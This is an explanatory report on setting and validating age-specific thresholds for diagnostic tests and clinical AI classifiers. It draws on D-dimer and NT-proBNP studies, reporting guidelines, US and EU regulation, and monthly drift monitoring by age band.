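The age-adjusted cut-off for D-dimer, the blood test for clots, is a smooth threshold that doctors have tested in practice. Researchers first compared the best cut-offs for ten-year age bands, then replaced them with a simple rule that sets the cut-off for patients over 50 at their age times ten, in μg/L. The cut-off is 800 at age 80 and 500 at age 50, the same as the old fixed cut-off, so there is no jump where the rule begins. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism*, a review of the trials, reports that the original study applied the rule retrospectively to 1,712 patients with a suspected clot in the lung. Among patients over 80, the share with a negative test rose from 9% to 21%, with no missed clots.

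The pooled analysis that Fatah and colleagues review, by Schouten and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2013), compared the two cut-offs at each age:

| Age | Specificity, fixed cut-off of 500 | Specificity, age-adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and under | 66.8% | Same cut-off |
| 51 to 60 | 57.6% | 62.3% |
| 61 to 70 | 39.4% | 49.5% |
| 71 to 80 | 24.5% | 44.2% |
| Over 80 | 14.7% | 35.2% |

Sensitivity stayed above 97% in every age group. The age-adjusted cut-off more than doubled specificity in patients over 80, but specificity still fell with age. Nearly two-thirds of the oldest patients without a clot tested positive.

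Both analyses applied the new cut-off to old records. Righini, Van Es and colleagues (2014), in *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism*, used it to decide which new patients needed a scan. Their study, ADJUST-PE, enrolled 3,346 patients, and 19% of those analysed had a clot in the lung, according to Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018). If doctors did not think a clot was highly likely and the D-dimer level was below the age-adjusted cut-off, the patient had no scan or treatment for a clot. The researchers followed these patients for three months.

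The most informative patients were the 331 whose D-dimer levels were above 500 but below their age-adjusted cut-off, because the old rule would have sent them for a scan. One of them had a clot during the three months of follow-up. Among 673 patients aged 75 or over whom doctors had not judged highly likely to have a clot, Righini and colleagues found that the age-adjusted cut-off ruled out a clot in 200 (29.7%), compared with 43 (6.4%) under the old rule, with no additional missed clots.

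A retrospective study without follow-up cannot show whether a new threshold is safe. Manners, Saad and Raye, in *Retrospective Single‐Centre Evaluation of Alternative D‐Dimer Thresholds* (2026), found that the age-adjusted cut-off might make diagnosis more efficient in older patients, but concluded that their data could not show whether it was safe. They had no follow-up, and their results included clinically important missed clots. Classifiers have the same problem. If doctors rarely investigated patients who scored below the old threshold, the records contain few diagnoses for them, and the evaluator can't tell how many were ill.

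### Estimating a smooth threshold from data

The age-times-ten rule is a convenient straight line, but an evaluator can also estimate from data how the threshold should change with age. Lee, van Es and colleagues (2023) do this for D-dimer in *Covariate-specific ROC curve analysis can accommodate differences between covariate subgroups*, using 21,621 patients from 16 studies. A covariate-specific ROC curve shows the sensitivity and specificity of every possible threshold for patients with a given characteristic, such as an age of 70. The researchers modelled the distribution of D-dimer levels separately for people with and without a clot, letting both distributions change with age. The threshold for 95% sensitivity at a given age is then the level that 95% of people of that age with a clot exceed.

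They also give thresholds for two broad age groups, in μg/L:

| Target sensitivity | Threshold under 50 | Specificity under 50 | Threshold at 50 and over | Specificity at 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 114 | 13% | 401 | 28% |
| 95% | 402 | 57% | 655 | 47% |
| 90% | 662 | 75% | 893 | 60% |

At 95% and 90% sensitivity, specificity is still lower in the older group, because D-dimer separates patients with and without clots less well at that age (an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.88 in the younger group). The estimates are less certain at 98% sensitivity, because they depend on the few people with a clot and an unusually low D-dimer level. For example, the interval for the younger group's threshold runs from 0 to 205.

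Thresholds also depend on how they are estimated. A pooled threshold for a given sensitivity should lie between the thresholds of the two age groups, since pooled sensitivity is an average of theirs. But the pooled thresholds that Lee and colleagues report (470, 686 and 910) are higher than both groups' at all three target sensitivities, probably because they calculated the pooled curve directly from the data and the age-specific curves with a smoothing model. An evaluator who uses such a model should therefore check on new patients that its thresholds reach the target sensitivity.

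### Age as a model input

A developer can also give the model the patient's age and let it learn how age changes the meaning of other findings. *Machine learning to optimize the diagnostic performance of natriuretic peptides* (Perez Vicencio, Doudesis and colleagues, 2026) compared a model of this kind, CoDE-HF, with the age-banded NT-proBNP cut-offs. CoDE-HF estimates the probability of acute heart failure from NT-proBNP, age and other variables such as kidney function, body mass index and heart rate. The data came from 10,369 patients in 14 studies. The prevalence of acute heart failure rose from 16% in patients under 50 to 58% in those aged 80 and over, and the median NT-proBNP level rose from 64 to 3,136 pg/mL.

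Both approaches use a high threshold to identify likely heart failure and a low one to rule it out. The low NT-proBNP threshold is 300 at every age.

| Measure | NT-proBNP, under 50 | NT-proBNP, 80 and over | CoDE-HF, under 50 | CoDE-HF, 80 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Specificity, high threshold | 87.8% | 68.1% | 97.9% | 80.8% |
| Positive predictive value, high threshold | 62.0% | 79.6% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
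| Share above the high threshold | 23.9% | 63.2% | 11.2% | 53.4% |
| Share of ruled-out patients without heart failure | 98.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| Share ruled out | 73% | 8.7% | 71.5% | 4.3% |

About 82% of younger patients and 83% of older patients above CoDE-HF's high threshold have heart failure, so a result above it means nearly the same thing at every age. Specificity is still 17 points lower in the older patients, as expected when a model uses age and the condition is more common in older people. With the age-banded cut-offs, specificity falls by a similar 20 points, and positive predictive value also varies with age.

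The higher specificity of CoDE-HF comes partly from a stricter high threshold. Its sensitivity at that threshold, calculated from the published shares, predictive values and prevalences, is about 57% in patients under 50 and 77% in those 80 and over, compared with about 93% and 87% for the NT-proBNP cut-offs. CoDE-HF also ranks patients better, as measured by AUROC, especially the oldest. But it has several inputs besides age and NT-proBNP, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of using age as a continuous input.

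CoDE-HF also leaves about 42% of patients aged 80 and over undecided, with scores between its two thresholds, compared with 17% of those under 50. That may be reasonable for patients who are hard to diagnose, but the clinic needs enough staff and tests to examine them.

The 14 studies also supplied the data for developing CoDE-HF, and none of them used the model to guide care. The University of Edinburgh, which employs several of the researchers, has filed a patent on CoDE-HF. The researchers plan a randomised trial.

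### When to declare a band unvalidated

None of these options works in some age bands. If the interval for sensitivity or specificity includes both acceptable and unacceptable values, performance at a new threshold will be as uncertain as it was at the old one. If the model ranks patients poorly, every threshold gives a bad result. Both problems can occur together, and collecting data from more patients solves only the first.

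Flores and colleagues advise against using their model in people older than those they studied, and against screening adolescents with it until someone has validated it in that group. Its AUROC in adolescents was 0.65, so even the thresholds that equalised sensitivity could not make it a good test. Lunit's chest X-ray software has European clearance only for people aged 14 and over, so younger children are outside its intended use, although it will still produce a score for them.

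A clinic that excludes an age band from the classifier can examine everyone in that band if it has the capacity. For the older patients in the running example, this is almost as good as using the classifier at a 10% threshold. If the clinic can't examine everyone, clinicians would have to choose whom to examine by their usual methods, and the evaluator should compare the classifier with those methods before concluding that excluding the band is safer.

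## Reporting, regulation and checks after release

A clinic deciding whether to use a classifier for its oldest patients needs published results for that age group, which are usually missing for radiology software. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, found 545 studies that tested a total of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 67 studies reported performance by age, and only 40 of those, about 7% of the total, also gave the number of patients in each age group.

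Newer studies were not clearly more likely to report results by age, sex or race, and company funding made no detectable difference. One researcher did the search, which ended in November 2024, so it may have missed some studies. Reporting looks no better in Japan, where none of 20 approved products came with performance figures by age, according to *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*.

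Walston and colleagues also calculate how badly a product could perform in one group without contradicting its overall figure:

lowest possible performance = 1 − (1 − overall performance) / group's share

How far a group's specificity can fall below the overall figure depends on the group's share of healthy people. In the breast tomosynthesis study, women aged 75 and over supplied about 9% of the cancer-free exams, and overall specificity was 93%. With those figures, specificity in these women could have been as low as 22%. The results by age were needed to show that it was 88%.

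### What the reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, describe its 27 items as minimum recommendations for reporting, and caution that the checklist does not measure a study's quality. These items bear most directly on age bands and thresholds:

| Item | What authors should report | What it leaves open |
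|---|---|---|
| 10 | How they arrived at the study size, and why it was sufficient | The size of any one age band |
| 12e | The performance measures they used, such as AUROC and calibration | Which measures to give by age |
| 12f, 24 | Any recalibration, overall or for particular groups, and the results | When a group needs recalibration |
| 14 | Any steps they took to make the model fair, and why | Whether to take any |
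| 15 | How they identified the thresholds | Applies only to studies that develop a model |
| 20a | The number of people with and without the condition | The same counts within each band |
| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Which subgroups, and where to divide the ages |

Because of the limit on item 15, a hospital that tests a company's software at the company's threshold can complete the checklist without explaining where the threshold came from. A study could also satisfy item 23a by reporting AUROC by age but specificity only for all patients combined, and its readers would miss a collapse like the one in the running example.

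STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which include most tests of software that flags patients. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for dental imaging, lists what STARD-AI adds to the older STARD checklist, including the origin of the data, evaluation on outside data, and fairness. STARD already has items for justifying the cut-off and stating whether it was fixed in advance, so an evaluator who follows both guidelines closes the gap in item 15.

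PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging studies, has 34 questions, 16 about developing a model and 18 about evaluating one, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. In an evaluation, a "no" or "probably no" to any question puts that part of the study at high risk of bias. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* reports that the analysis questions cover whether the sample was large enough. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* notes new criteria on algorithmic bias and on how well the data represent patients.

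None of the three sets a minimum number of healthy people per age band, so an evaluator has to choose one, for example about 290, which keeps the interval for specificity within ten points. Authors also may not follow a guideline. *TRIAGE*, a review of how researchers assess clinical AI, reports that diagnostic papers frequently omit how the threshold was selected and how the tool performed in subgroups.

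### The US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA encourages manufacturers to report results by group but does not generally require this for clearance. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends reporting performance by subgroup, such as age group. OPEN MINDS, a US health-care trade publisher, says the guidance suggests that manufacturers report demographic data or justify its absence. The publisher also reports an analysis of 24 AI devices cleared for use in dementia, in which 12 lacked information about the training or validation data.

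A manufacturer that wants to change a threshold after clearance must file a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new threshold for one age band could easily do so, since it changes which patients the device flags. Since December 2022, federal law has also allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in a submission, describing the intended changes and how they will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again. A hospital that wants an age-specific threshold should ask the manufacturer whether the cleared instructions or such a plan already cover it.

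### The US rule against discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination on grounds including age in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule on decision support tools, § 92.210, applies the ban to software that clinicians use in patient care. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, an unofficial copy of the rule, includes an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure age. Providers must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools, according to a letter on AI from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The rule sets no timetable for these checks, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide.

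The rule was still in force in mid-2026. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register notice (2026) does not list § 92.210 among the affected provisions, and it confirms that the unlisted provisions remain in force. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for unintended unequal effects under a different law, Title VI, which covers race, colour and national origin. That change does not apply to age, though it may mean the department is less inclined to act on unequal results alone.

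The rule does not ban age as an input or mention thresholds, so it does not directly settle whether age-specific thresholds are allowed. A threshold that depends on age makes age an input to the tool as the hospital uses it, so a hospital should assume that the duties to identify and reduce risk apply. Using the same threshold for all ages does not guarantee compliance either, because the general ban covers every decision support tool, including an X-ray model that flags most healthy older people, even if age is not an input.

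Regulations under the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, on which Section 1557 draws, allow a programme to use age as a stand-in for something it needs to know but cannot practically measure in each person. This exception might protect a threshold that adjusts for the normal rise of a blood marker with age. It would probably give weaker support to a threshold that uses age as a stand-in for frailty, which a doctor can assess directly. In either case, the hospital's best protection is a written record of the harm ratio, the calibration in each age band and the net benefit of the alternatives.

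### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. For a classifier used on older patients, this would naturally mean results by age, but the Act does not prescribe age bands, measures or a minimum level of performance.

The duty does not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

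European device law requires companies to monitor how their products perform after sale. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* notes that companies do not have to publish what they find, so a hospital usually has to do its own checks.

### Why a threshold that passed can fail

A clinic's patients may differ in age from the test patients, even within one age band. In the earlier group of 1,000 people aged 65 and over, most were under 75 and specificity was 52%. If a clinic near several care homes instead saw 200 people aged 65 to 74, 300 aged 75 to 84 and 500 aged 85 or over, specificity for the whole band would fall to 40%, although the model had not changed.

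Prevalence can also differ between testing and use. In the earlier example, half of the older patients were ill where the tool was tested, compared with 20% in general practice, where it was then used. The scores are then too high, but sensitivity and specificity may not change, so the problem can go unnoticed. At a 20% threshold, a clinic that meant to accept four false alarms per detected case would accept 16 at the cut-off. Raising the threshold on the uncorrected scores to 50% would bring that back to four and increase net benefit from 77 to 109 per 1,000 older patients.

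Adjusting a model for one hospital's data does not reliably help at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on one collection for *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, the preprint of their study of age information in medical images. On that collection, the ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Methods designed to remove differences between groups, used in some of the models, could close such gaps with little loss of AUROC.

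The researchers then tested the models on other X-ray collections. Models with a high AUROC on their original data generally kept it on the new data. Fairness gaps, the differences between groups in how often a model missed illness, were much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps on the original data tended to have larger gaps on the new data, and in 3 more the correlation was weak. For fluid around the lungs, however, the correlation between age gaps on the original and new data was 0.98. Because the gaps compare rates of missed illness, they do not show directly whether specificity would carry over.

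Later results are also mixed. Kurian and colleagues' method for removing age information stopped helping when the test patients were older than the training patients, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues' common thresholds kept sensitivity close to its target in the following year's round of the same survey. Thresholds may carry over better between years of one data source than between hospitals, but two studies are too few to be sure.

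### What to track in each age band

Each month, a clinic can record three figures for every band:

- The share of patients flagged. This needs no diagnoses, so it is the first figure to show a change.
- The confirmed share of those flagged, which is the positive predictive value. It arrives later, after the follow-up tests, and is reliable only if nearly all flagged patients have them.
- The share who turn out to be ill in a random sample of unflagged patients. This costs extra tests, but nothing else reveals missed cases.

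Together they give the operating point. If F is the share flagged, C the confirmed share of those flagged and M the share of unflagged patients who are ill:

sensitivity = F × C / (F × C + (1 − F) × M)

specificity = (1 − F) × (1 − M) / ((1 − F) × (1 − M) + F × (1 − C))

The table shows four situations for the 1,000 older patients in the running example, at a 10% threshold. In the last two, a change such as a new scanner or laboratory method shifts the evidence for every older patient by one standard deviation.

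| What changes | Flagged | Confirmed share of flagged | Ill among unflagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 874 | 56% | 7 of 126 | 99% | 24% |
| Prevalence falls from 50% to 20% | 807 | 24% | 3 of 193 | 99% | 24% |
| Scores drift up | 978 | 51% | 0 of 22 | Almost 100% | 4% |
| Scores drift down | 638 | 70% | 56 of 362 | 89% | 61% |

When prevalence falls, the share of patients flagged barely changes, but the share of flagged patients confirmed ill more than halves. When scores drift up, the confirmed share hardly changes, but the tool clears almost no one. Downward drift is the most dangerous of these changes because it looks like an improvement. The tool flags fewer people and a larger share of them are confirmed ill, but it misses 56 ill patients instead of 7.

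Monthly samples of unflagged patients are too small to interpret on their own. Suppose the clinic tests 20 unflagged older patients a month and combines the results over three months. Normally, about three of the 60 will be ill. If the clinic investigates whenever at least eight are ill, it will investigate needlessly in about 2% of three-month periods without drift, and it will detect the downward drift about 73% of the time. Age bands with few patients need longer periods. The clinic should also repeat the calibration check once it has enough confirmed diagnoses, and sooner after any change in software, equipment or referral rules.

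### A reporting template for one age band

An evaluator can fill in one copy of the table for each age band, including bands too small to support a conclusion. The right-hand column shows the older group in the running example, with invented details where the example gives none. Ranges are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Age band, and when the evaluator chose it | Older group, chosen before seeing any results |
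| Setting and recruitment | Consecutive patients at the clinic that will use the tool |
| Patients with and without the condition | 500 with, 500 without |
| Patients whose true status is unknown | None |
| Threshold and the reason for it | 10%, because clinicians accept nine false alarms per detected case |
| Data used to fit the threshold | None, because it follows from the harm ratio |
| Share flagged | 874 of 1,000, or 87% (85% to 89%) |
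| Sensitivity | 493 of 500, or 99% (97% to 99%) |
| Specificity | 119 of 500, or 24% (20% to 28%) |
| Specificity in the other bands | 77% in younger patients |
| Positive predictive value, beside prevalence | 56% (53% to 60%), beside 50% |
| AUROC within the band | 0.86, the same as in younger patients |
| Calibration intercept and slope | 0 and 1 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 451 with the tool, 444 if the clinic flags everyone |
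| Other thresholds considered | 20%, with a net benefit of 445 |
| Decision, and who made it | Keep 10%; the clinic's doctors and a patient panel |
| Monthly checks, and what triggers a review | The three figures above; eight or more ill among 60 unflagged patients |
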